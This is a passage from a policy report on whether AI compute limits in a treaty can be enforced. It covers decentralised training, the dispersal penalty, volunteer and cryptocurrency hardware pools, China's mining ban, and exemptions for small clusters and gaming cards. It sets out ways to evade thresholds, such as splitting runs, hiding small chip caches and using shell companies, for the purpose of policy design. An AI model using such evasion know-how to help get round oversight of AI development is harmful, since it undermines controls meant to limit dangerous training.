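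| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
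| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 70B on this test with little more than half the compute, though it did worse on some others, such as a test of common-sense reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). This shows that about 20 sites at a time can produce a working model at this scale, which the weak results of the two earlier runs had left in doubt. Training over the internet may still have made the model worse, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and better training text since then could have hidden the loss. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled.

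Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after the main training, needs even less communication. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. Most of the chips only generate attempts, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a global network open to anyone. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. But the run started from a capable existing model, and the new version seemed to perform worse than the original on a later benchmark, for reasons that remain unclear.

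### How far these runs trail the frontier

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs used roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Epoch AI calculated that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

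The paper does not expect this to happen before 2030. It identifies hardware as a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, since a volunteer network would need an enormous number of chips. Based on earlier volunteer projects and cryptocurrency mining, it estimates that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

For a treaty, how close these runs are to its compute ceiling matters more than how close they are to the frontier. Covenant-72B used 48 times the compute at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval, and a run with about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B would break the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20-fold growth a year, that doubling would take about three months. A treaty would make such a run illegal, but the methods would still be public, and a government with its own chips would not need to recruit volunteers or guard against bad updates from strangers.

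### What dispersal costs

Sites that train separately on different text move the model in somewhat different directions, so averaging their results cancels out part of their work. More of the work is lost as the number of sites grows.

Charles and colleagues measured this with one, two, four and eight copies of models ranging from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight copies, the smallest model's prediction error (its "loss") was 3.9% higher than after ordinary training. For the largest, it was 1.1% higher. They summarised their results in a formula, where *N* is the number of parameters and *M* the number of copies:

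loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

An increase of one or two per cent in loss matters because even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. Under the formula, a developer must make the model larger by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118, to cancel the effect of *M* copies. In these experiments the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. The compute penalty is therefore a factor of M^0.236, which is 1.6 for eight copies.

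Epoch AI takes a penalty factor of 1.5 from the same study and assumes that each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the penalty by another 1.5, which gives a sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites. The formula above gives almost ninefold. Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation naive, and both figures extrapolate far beyond the eight copies the study tested. Neither INTELLECT-1 nor Covenant-72B combined more than 20 updates at a time.

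Some evidence suggests that the real penalty could be worse. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues used eight times as much compute when they went from eight sites to 64, but perplexity only improved from 15.02 to 14.96. Most of the additional compute was wasted. However, the model had just 150 million parameters and had already been trained on a lot of text, so it may have had little room to improve.

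Other results suggest that the penalty shrinks as models grow. When Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of copies, the curves for several copies fell faster than the curve for ordinary training. If those curves held, four copies would match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, and eight copies at around 10 billion. In the study's larger runs, however, loss with four copies was still 0.18% higher than in ordinary training at 4 billion parameters, and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. Two copies did slightly better than ordinary training at both sizes. The penalty is therefore small for a few sites, but we can only guess how large it would be for hundreds.

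### Two national totals, together and dispersed

The table uses the chips-to-compute formula to show how much the dispersal penalty matters for a limit on a country's total. It covers 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a year, with the same 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation as before. In the dispersed case, each site has 16 H100-equivalents, so the smaller total is spread over 63 sites and the larger over 625. The range reflects the two estimates of the penalty, which put efficiency at 0.38 to 0.45 for 63 sites and 0.22 to 0.28 for 625. The last column assumes a much larger penalty than either estimate, with dispersal wasting 90% of the compute.

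| Undeclared total (H100-equivalents) | At one site (FLOP) | Dispersed, estimated penalty (FLOP) | Dispersed, 90% wasted (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6–7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3–4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Every figure in the table is above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. With the estimated penalty applied, 1,000 dispersed H100-equivalents could do about twice as much effective training as DeepSeek-V3 received. 10,000 dispersed H100-equivalents could do more training than 1,000 in a single hall, and would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers.

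In some respects, the calculation overstates what the dispersed sites could do. It leaves out the time that chips spend waiting for updates and the limit that a site's memory places on model size. It also assumes that chips reach 50% of their peak speed, but INTELLECT-1's reached 36% to 41%, which would lower all the figures by about a quarter. Even so, efficiency would have to fall to about 6% before 1,000 H100-equivalents could no longer reach the ceiling within a year, and to about 0.6% for 10,000. In MIRI's own modelling, Rahman also found that sites below the proposed limit could together exceed existing training thresholds at extra cost.

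Dispersal therefore makes chips less useful but not harmless. On these estimates, negotiators who knew that a country's undeclared chips were all in small clusters could accept a total two to five times higher for the same risk. They would still need a limit on the total, and they would need to be sure that the chips were dispersed, because the same number in one place would be far more useful.

### The dispute over what this means for policy

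Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in autumn 2024 that the technique could undo regulation based on compute. His article in Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, was mainly about American proposals to make data centres check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power. He wrote that anyone who wanted to avoid such checks could use the threshold to work out how finely to divide a training run. He expected the methods to improve because almost everyone in the field stood to gain, from large companies short of electricity to universities and Chinese developers short of chips.

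Ball noted that nobody yet knew whether a training run could span data centres with different owners, whether it could use different kinds of chips, or how many sites could join. Within months, INTELLECT-1 was trained across data centres with different owners, and Google has since trained one model on two generations of its chips. The number of sites that could join is still uncertain. Ball concluded that governments should stop relying on thresholds and build the institutions they will need to cope with AI they do not control.

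Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer for its 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, however many buildings they spread it over. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing. The article adds that each data centre would still be too big to hide, and that laying fibre-optic cables to connect several would be conspicuous.

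These arguments are good for frontier models, which may soon need gigawatts of power, but much weaker for a treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A single site with 64 H100-equivalents could reach that ceiling in a year. The chips would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices, and far more than a dozen organisations can afford that. The point about cables is also out of date, since Google's run across four regions used speeds that data centres can largely get from existing connections, and Covenant-72B used the public internet. The article itself warns that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make training easier to disperse and harder to track.

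In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. Large companies already use distributed training, and both GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were trained across more than one data centre. Kryś et al. worry that the same methods make "compute structuring" more feasible, in which a developer splits a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. They do not know how likely anyone is to try this, and they recommend that cloud providers share information so that someone can see the parts together.

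Kryś and colleagues also stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use their chips but does not reduce the number they need. Large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers discover, so whoever has the most chips keeps the advantage, and export controls still matter.

Ball's criticism applies most strongly to thresholds for a single facility or customer, because a developer can evade them by splitting up a training run. Tracking purchases, as Heim and Pilz suggest, avoids that problem because it links chips to an owner, and through the owner to a country, however many buildings the chips are in. If dispersed training continues to improve, that is a reason for a treaty to rely more on the limit on a country's total undeclared chips.

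## What volunteer computing and cryptocurrency mining show about pooled hardware

The largest training runs over the internet have combined about 20 sites at a time, far fewer than the thousands of caches that a site threshold could leave exempt. Two older practices have pooled many more machines: volunteer computing, in which people lend spare computing time to scientific projects without pay, and cryptocurrency mining, in which people run machines to earn digital coins. Neither has produced a large AI model, but both show how much scattered hardware people will pool, and mining also shows how well a government can find it.

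### Folding@home in spring 2020

Folding@home simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers. By January 2020 it was down to about 30,000 users, according to IPS News, but many more volunteers joined after it began simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* reported that the network grew from 98.7 petaFLOPS at the beginning of March to 470 soon after (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). On 25 March the project announced that it had passed one exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. When it passed 1.5 exaFLOPS, it was using 4.63 million processor cores and almost 430,000 GPUs, according to TechSpot's *Folding@Home exceeds 1.5 ExaFLOPS in the battle against Covid-19*. By 13 April the project claimed about 2.4 exaFLOPS, according to Windows Central's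 *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives a lower peak of 1.2 exaFLOPS, from over 2 million devices. The project publishes two measures of speed, and the higher one counts some graphics-card operations as several ordinary ones, which may explain much of the difference. Long calls the peak temporary; according to the project's announcements, the network stayed above one exaFLOPS for at least 19 days.

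BOINC, the software behind many other volunteer projects, is a better guide to how much computing power volunteers provide in normal times. Its projects have typically run at between 20 and 100 petaFLOPS in total, on a few hundred thousand computers or fewer.

To convert Folding@home's peak to H100-equivalents, divide Long's figure by the H100's 16-bit speed:

(1.2 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 1,200 H100-equivalents

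It therefore took about 1,650 donated devices to match one H100. The project's figure of 2.4 exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 2,400 H100s, and BOINC's usual range is equivalent to 20 to 100. This method understates the volunteers' capacity for protein simulation, which mostly uses 32-bit arithmetic, because an H100 is roughly fifteen times slower at 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. For training, the 16-bit comparison is fairer than a 32-bit one, since most home graphics cards of the time lacked the special circuits that make 16-bit arithmetic fast.

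Long compares the peak with Meta's plan to buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which is nearly 300 times as much capacity. A more useful comparison for a treaty is with 1,000 caches of 16 H100-equivalents each. Their owner would have 7 to 13 times the capacity of the largest volunteer network ever assembled, without needing to recruit volunteers.

### Why protein simulations split up and training does not

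Folding@home's server sends each computer a small job, such as briefly simulating one protein from a given starting position. The computer works alone, perhaps for hours, and sends back the result. The project compared the simulations to lottery tickets (quoted in NVIDIA, 2020), because running more of them improves the chance of a useful find and none depends on another. If a volunteer switches off a laptop, the server gives that job to someone else. *Citizen Scientists Create an Exascale Computer to Combat COVID-19* (2020) reports that the network simulated 0.1 seconds of protein movement this way, which is a very long time for a molecule.

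Unlike cryptocurrency mining, training can't be split into independent tasks, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Even with DiLoCo, sites must regularly merge their results, and each needs enough memory for its copy of the model.

Long lists five things that training on a volunteer network would need. It would have to:

- work over ordinary internet connections
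- split a model too large for any one machine
- let machines come and go
- survive deliberate sabotage by some participants
- cope with machines of very different speeds.

In late 2024, no system did all five. The largest model Long describes as successfully trained on volunteers' own consumer hardware had 72.5 million parameters and took 22 days to train. A server with eight V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, would have needed over three months. Covenant-72B has since trained a model a thousand times larger with participants who came and went, but it avoided the memory problem by admitting only those with powerful data-centre servers.

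Memory and merging limit training here more than a shortage of arithmetic does. If Folding@home's machines could have trained a model at half their combined speed for those 19 days, they would have done about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the MIRI draft's ceiling. Extrapolating the previous section's two estimates of the dispersal penalty to 2 million sites cuts that by a factor of 17 to 31. Nobody has tested the penalty at anything like that scale, and a model small enough to fit on a typical home computer of 2020 would have been a poor use of so much compute anyway.

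### Ethereum and the effect of payment

Until 15 September 2022 the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people to run its network. Their machines, mostly ordinary graphics cards, guessed at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the network rewarded whoever found one. At the peak, in spring 2022, miners made about 10¹⁵ guesses per second between them. Nobody counted the cards, but the speed of common models gives a range. AMD's older RX 580 makes about 30 million guesses per second, and Nvidia's RTX 3080 about 100 million:

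10¹⁵ ÷ (30 × 10⁶) ≈ 33 million cards

10¹⁵ ÷ (100 × 10⁶) = 10 million cards

The real fleet was a mixture, and it included some machines built only for mining, so these figures are rough. For training, an RX 580 performs about 6 trillion operations per second and an RTX 3080 about 60 trillion at 16 bits. Converted to H100-equivalents, the two extremes are:

33 million × (6 × 10¹²) ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 200,000

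10 million × (60 × 10¹²) ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 600,000

| Pool | Hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| BOINC, typical | Up to a few hundred thousand computers | 20–100 |
| Folding@home, spring 2020 | Over 2 million devices | 1,200–2,400 |
| 1,000 caches at MIRI's site threshold | 16,000 H100s | 16,000 |
| Ethereum mining, spring 2022 | 10–33 million graphics cards | 200,000–600,000 |
| Meta's planned purchases to the end of 2024 | 350,000 H100s | 350,000 |

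Even on the lowest estimate, paid mining gathered about 80 times as much computing capacity as volunteer computing did at its peak. Folding@home's volunteers mostly lent computers they already owned, for a few weeks. Ethereum's miners earned well over $10 billion in 2021, so they bought cards for the purpose and ran them day and night for years. Yet the largest pool of graphics cards ever assembled had only about as much raw arithmetic capacity as one company's AI chips did two years later.

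Long, whose company Pluralis Research works on decentralised training, argues from Bitcoin mining's electricity use that a network that paid its contributors could outgrow any company's data centres. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times as much as 350,000 H100s at full power. But Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation and cannot train AI models, so their capacity in H100-equivalents is zero. The comparison shows how much money and electricity a reward can attract. It is also out of date, because the world now has about 20 million leading AI chips, which at a kilowatt each would draw more than Bitcoin mining did in 2022.

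Paying for training is harder than paying for mining, because a network can check a miner's answer with one quick calculation. There is no equally quick way to check that a stranger has computed a gradient honestly. Long calls this a core problem, since anyone paid for contributions has a reason to fake them. Long proposes paying contributors with shares in the finished model. That works only if nobody can copy the model out of the network, because a copy would run more cheaply in an ordinary data centre and the shares would lose their value.

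When Ethereum stopped paying for mining, the pool of mining hardware broke up almost at once. Some miners switched to smaller coins, which soon paid too little to cover the electricity. Many sold their cards second-hand, to gamers among others, and a few companies turned to renting out GPUs for other work. Nobody kept a register of the cards, so if a treaty had covered such hardware, millions of sales would have gone untraced in a few months.

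A site threshold would also have missed most of the miners. Reaching a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents takes about 270 RTX 3080s or over 2,500 RX 580s, so someone with a garage full of cards would have been far below it. Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents could build up with almost no declarations from people at home.

### What China's mining ban shows about hidden machines

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the following weeks the main mining provinces ordered miners to shut down. This was a rare test of whether a strong state can clear a particular kind of computer from its territory.

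The best-known measurements, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at 46% in April 2021 and at zero in July and August. The share jumped to 22% in September and was still about 21% in January 2022.

Miners usually join pools, which combine their work and divide the rewards. The centre asked several large pools where their members' internet addresses were, added up the computing power in each country, and assumed that other miners were spread the same way. The pools that took part covered only about a third of all mining, and several had Chinese roots, so their members may not have been typical. A miner could also appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there.

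That last flaw makes the zero hard to believe. Miners would have had to switch off or export every machine by July, then bring a fifth of the world's mining back to China in September. The centre thought it more likely that many had kept mining through the summer behind foreign connections and later became confident enough to use Chinese ones. If so, much of the hardware counted in September had never left China. The 22% is also uncertain, because it would leave out miners who still used foreign connections.

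If the measured 21% share is accurate, it represents about 3.6 of Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts. Long's margin of error for Bitcoin's consumption gives a range of 2.4 to 4.8 gigawatts. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that could power 2.4 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the AI computing power available to China falls within that range. Even if the true share was only a quarter of the measured share, a great deal of illegal hardware was still running months after the ban.

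The authorities looked for miners mainly through their electricity use. Mining machines draw the same power day and night, unlike a household or most workshops, so local governments told power companies to look for unusual consumption and cut miners off. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tips. Officials in Jiangsu and Zhejiang also traced internet traffic to mining pools and found some of the machines in public institutions, where the miners were not paying for the power. Miners adapted by spreading their machines across several sites so that no single site stood out, and by buying electricity directly from small hydroelectric dams that did not feed the main grid.

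These methods would work less well against small caches of AI chips. An exempt cache's power draw is unremarkable for a small business, and an operator with a legitimate company as cover could explain the steady load. The larger difference is that China's government wanted to find the miners and could use the power companies, the police and the internet providers to do it. Under a treaty, the government might be the one hiding the chips, and foreign inspectors would have none of that help unless the agreement gave it to them. On the other hand, some local officials may have tolerated miners who brought in money, so the ban's results probably understate what a determined search could find.

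### Phones and home computers

The largest pool would be the world's ordinary phones and computers, which no proposed treaty would count. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Scott Alexander defends the plan's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The figure is second-hand, and Alexander does not explain how it was derived.

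A rough calculation can test whether the number is reasonable. Suppose the world has 7 billion phones and computers, and the run matches Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The network would need about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, or about 80 to 165 billion from each of 350 to 700 million devices. Folding@home's devices averaged 600 billion per second in 2020, so the estimate allows for each device losing roughly three-quarters or more of its speed.

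The losses would probably be larger, so the plan's figure seems to understate how hard this would be. If the dispersal penalty kept growing at the rate Epoch AI assumes, 350 million devices would waste about 98% of their work, and the run would need more than half of all the devices in the world. Phones would also have to split the model into thousands of pieces and pass intermediate results over mobile connections.

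Alexander's main argument does not depend on the exact percentage. He writes that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many devices, but not in secret. An AI-driven economic boom could still pose a risk, according to the plan, by greatly increasing the production of consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, the plan would cap it with tradable permits or require makers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

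### What carries over to AI chips

The reasons home computers make a poor training network mostly do not apply to caches of AI chips. Memory is the clearest example. At Rahman's figure of 14 to 16 GB per billion parameters, a graphics card with 8 GB can train a model of about half a billion parameters by itself, and a 72-billion-parameter model would have to be split across about 130 such cards. Mining rigs were especially unsuited to training a split model because miners often attached each card through a single slow connector, which was enough for mining puzzles. An exempt cache of 16 H100s can hold a full copy of the 72-billion-parameter model, and fast links connect the chips within each server.

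Network links between sites hinder caches of undeclared chips less than they hinder phones, but the traffic is easier to detect than mining traffic was. A mining machine exchanges very little data with its pool, while a site in a training run like Covenant-72B would receive an average of roughly 250 Mbit/s around the clock. An internet provider could notice that, although a business that handles video might have a similar traffic pattern.

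Alexander's point about secrecy holds for any pool that has to recruit. Folding@home and Ethereum grew because they advertised, and anybody could look up their size. A government or company that buys its own chips does not need to advertise. It would need a few staff at each site, or staff who travel between sites. For 1,000 caches, that means hundreds of people, compared with the million or more who joined Folding@home.

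A single owner also does not have to pay strangers, check their work for fraud or stop them from copying the model, as an open network does, and it can give every site identical equipment. No single party can halt a model on an open network, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". Ethereum's miners left as soon as the payments ended, which suggests that a network without an owner can still be fragile. A state-run network would not depend on payments, but it would have a command structure, a budget and a purchasing office that investigators could look for.

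Mining is therefore the better precedent for how much computing capacity small holdings can reach in total. Volunteer computing is a poor guide to what a determined owner could do with such holdings. The 1,000 caches in the table have at most 8% of the capacity of Ethereum's miners, but they are much better suited to training, and one buyer could assemble them.

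## What exemptions for small clusters and consumer GPUs gain and cost

If a treaty had no exemptions, nobody could lawfully keep a thousand small caches of undeclared chips. But officials would have to register the AI chips in every university department and small firm, and perhaps the graphics cards in people's homes. Exemptions avoid that intrusion, but inspectors never see the exempt hardware, and better training methods make it more useful every year.

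### What an exemption spares people

The draft by Scher and colleagues places heavy obligations on anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is very onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. It might be onerous for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines.

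An exempt owner avoids all of this but must still obey the limits on training. A laboratory with 12 H100s can do a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, but it needs approval for a larger one, even though no inspector routinely checks.

The exemption also keeps inspectors out of homes, which probably matters most for political acceptance. A rule about "GPUs" can sound like a rule about gaming computers, and a government would more easily ratify a treaty that affects a few thousand organisations than one that affects millions of voters.

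### Four possible thresholds

The table compares four site thresholds. The lower prices use Burga's figure in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* of $42.5 million for 1,700 H100-equivalents, or $25,000 each. The higher prices use Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16. The typical owners are rough guesses. The last column shows how long a site at the threshold would take to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, at the 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation.

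| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Price in 2025 | Typical owner | Most owners there could be | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000–31,000 | Researcher or enthusiast with a powerful workstation | 5.8 million | 32 years |
| 16 | $400,000–500,000 | University laboratory or start-up | 360,000 | 2 years |
| 100 | $2.5–3.1 million | Research institute or medium-sized company | 58,000 | 4 months |
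| 1,000 | $25–31 million | National computing centre or cloud company | 5,800 | 12 days |

Nobody has published a count of owners at each level, so the fourth column gives an upper limit. Epoch AI reports that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total. That leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else, enough for at most 5,800 owners with 1,000 each. The true numbers must be far lower, because AI developers and Chinese technology companies hold much of the remainder in large blocks.

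Even so, the limits give a sense of the workload. Nuclear inspectors monitor just over 700 declared facilities worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. A threshold of 1,000 might require similar effort or a few times more, while a threshold of 1 could require inspectors to deal with hundreds of thousands of owners.

A threshold of 100 H100-equivalents would spare more laboratories than 16 does, but a single exempt site could then break the training ban within four months. The MIRI draft keeps the threshold at 16 and asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It does not require a formal register of those sales, partly because the drafters expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger clusters, though they don't estimate how many.

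### What an exempt cluster can do by itself

The MIRI draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, compared with two years to train a prohibited model from scratch. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with over 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The cluster's owner could start from one of these, although the cluster's memory would limit the choice.

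Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* warns that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster if someone stole or released it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which is within MIRI's memory limit of 1,280 GB. An exemption for 16 chips therefore depends on keeping dangerous models from being trained or leaked anywhere. If one leaked, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters.

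### Gaming cards as AI chips

The best gaming cards are not far behind data-centre chips in speed. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to compare three generations of its top gaming card with two data-centre chips. Its measure of speed is "total processing performance", which is also used in American export rules and the MIRI draft. This is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

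| Chip | Year | Market | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | Gaming | 2,272 | 0.14 | 24 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | Gaming | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | Gaming | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 |
| H100 | 2022 | Data centre | 15,824 | 1 | 80 |
| B200 | 2024 | Data centre | 36,000 | 2.3 | 192 |

On this measure, 38 RTX 5090s exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. At the launch price of $1,999 each, they cost about $76,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. But the measure overstates how useful they are for training. Training software usually keeps running totals in 32-bit numbers, which Nvidia's gaming cards do at half speed, so an RTX 5090 provides about 0.21 H100-equivalents in training. It also lacks the fast direct links that join H100s in a server.

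The MIRI draft has no exemption for gaming cards. It counts any GPU as an AI chip and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. Under a literal reading, an internet café with 38 top-end gaming computers would be a covered chip cluster that its owner would have to declare.

In early 2024, Nvidia said that over 100 million of its RTX gaming cards were in use. If the average card matches an RTX 3060, a mid-range card from 2021, it has about a fortieth of an H100's speed in training, or a twentieth on the export measure. The cards would then total 2.5 to 5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 20 million for AI chips. A country with 1% of the cards would have 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents in its homes and offices. Even without data-centre chips, that is well above the earlier example of a national tolerance of 10,000.

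Gaming cards would therefore dominate a national total that included them, even though they are a poor substitute for AI chips. They have little memory, and large numbers of home computers are hard to combine for training. Drafters could exclude them in several ways, which would differ in how well they work as hardware changes.

**Product class.** American export rules treat a chip more leniently if it is not "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". This test is easy to apply and exempts every gaming card. But it exempts more computing power with each faster generation, and manufacturers choose how to market their chips. Buyers can also use gaming cards in datacenters. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s to fit in servers and doubled their memory to 48 GB.

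A treaty could exempt any chip below a fixed speed. One of the limits in the American export rules is a total processing performance of 4,800. The top gaming card of 2020 was well below that limit, but the top gaming card of 2022 exceeded it, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. Under a fixed speed limit, more ordinary cards would lose the exemption with every generation, and manufacturers would design products to sit just below the limit.

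Top gaming cards gained only 8 GB of memory between 2020 and 2025, while their speed nearly tripled. Exempting chips with up to, say, 48 GB would therefore keep covering gaming cards for longer than an exemption based on speed. But it would leave out a growing range of desktop machines that people buy to run AI models at home. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB, and Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB, shared between the processor and the graphics chip. Drafters could instead exempt chips without high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards do not use. But that would also exempt any data-centre chip without it, such as the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025 with 128 GB of the type of memory found in gaming cards.

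An exemption for chips without fast direct links to other chips would cover Nvidia's recent gaming cards. It would become less useful as training methods that need less communication between chips improve, because slow links would then hinder training less.

An exemption that combines several criteria is probably safest. It could cover chips sold for gaming with less than 48 GB of memory, provided nobody installs more than a certain number in one place. The technical body would have to review both limits with every new generation of chips.

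### The AI Diffusion Rule and its small orders

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited AI chips both for individual firms and for whole countries. The rule was an export control rather than a treaty, and the government later withdrew it, but it shows how an exemption can undermine a national limit. It left 18 close partners almost unrestricted and set a presumption that BIS would refuse sales to China, Russia and about twenty other places. Most countries fell in between.

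Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. BIS would normally approve export licences until a country reached its allocation, and would then refuse them. A country could double its allocation by giving the American government certain assurances, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

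The rule also had an exception for small orders. Any firm in these countries could receive 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence. Those chips did not count towards the country's allocation, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from a Washington think tank, points out. The number of firms that would match the whole national figure in one year is

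790,000,000 ÷ 26,900,000 ≈ 29.4

Thirty firms buying the maximum would therefore have doubled the number of chips a country could receive. The exception renewed every calendar year, while the allocation covered all three years, so ten firms buying the maximum in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had the same effect.

1,700 H100-equivalents is over 100 times the MIRI draft's site threshold. A firm that put one year's purchases in a single hall could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. BIS was worried about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the firm could reach in about two years.

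BIS anticipated some splitting. It applied the annual limit to the ultimate parent company, so a corporation could not multiply its quota by ordering through subsidiaries, and it required exporters to ship directly to the buyer. But enforcement relied heavily on buyers' statements. CSIS notes that a firm that had used up its quota could buy through another firm with quota left, and exporters would generally not see the second transfer.

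Burga expected the exception to be the weakest part of the system, because a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. He proposed cutting the annual limit to about 200 chips per firm in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, unless the chips had approved security features, such as a way to check their location. The table shows how many firms it would take to match the national allocation under each limit.

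| Annual limit per firm | Buying for one year | Buying for two years | Buying for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 H100-equivalents | 30 firms | 15 firms | 10 firms |
| About 200 H100-equivalents | 247 firms | 124 firms | 83 firms |

The lower limit would hardly change a smuggler's costs. Setting up 247 shell companies at $4,000 each would cost about $1 million, compared with $1.25 billion for the chips. The lower limit would mainly help because 247 new companies, each ordering 200 AI chips, would be much easier to notice than 30.

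BIS could have closed more of the gap by counting small orders towards each country's allocation. It would already have received a certificate for every buyer and advance notice of shipments of about 200 chips or more, so it could have kept a rough total. But small buyers would then have competed with large ones for the same allocation, and a data-centre company might have used it up before a university could order.

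The allocation also did not count chips exported before 2025, and data centres with special approval could buy chips beyond it, so a country could have far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents without breaking the rule. A treaty's national tolerance would have the same weakness if exempt chips did not count towards it.

### Better methods and a fixed threshold

An exemption that is safe when a treaty begins may become unsafe as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

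The table shows how several rates of algorithmic progress would affect a cluster of 16 H100s, which today would need two years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle columns show how long the cluster would need to train an equally capable model with the methods available one and two years from now. To keep the training time at two years, the exemption threshold would have to fall as methods improve. The last column shows when it would reach a single RTX 5090.

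| Yearly efficiency gain | Time needed after one year | Time needed after two years | Threshold falls to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
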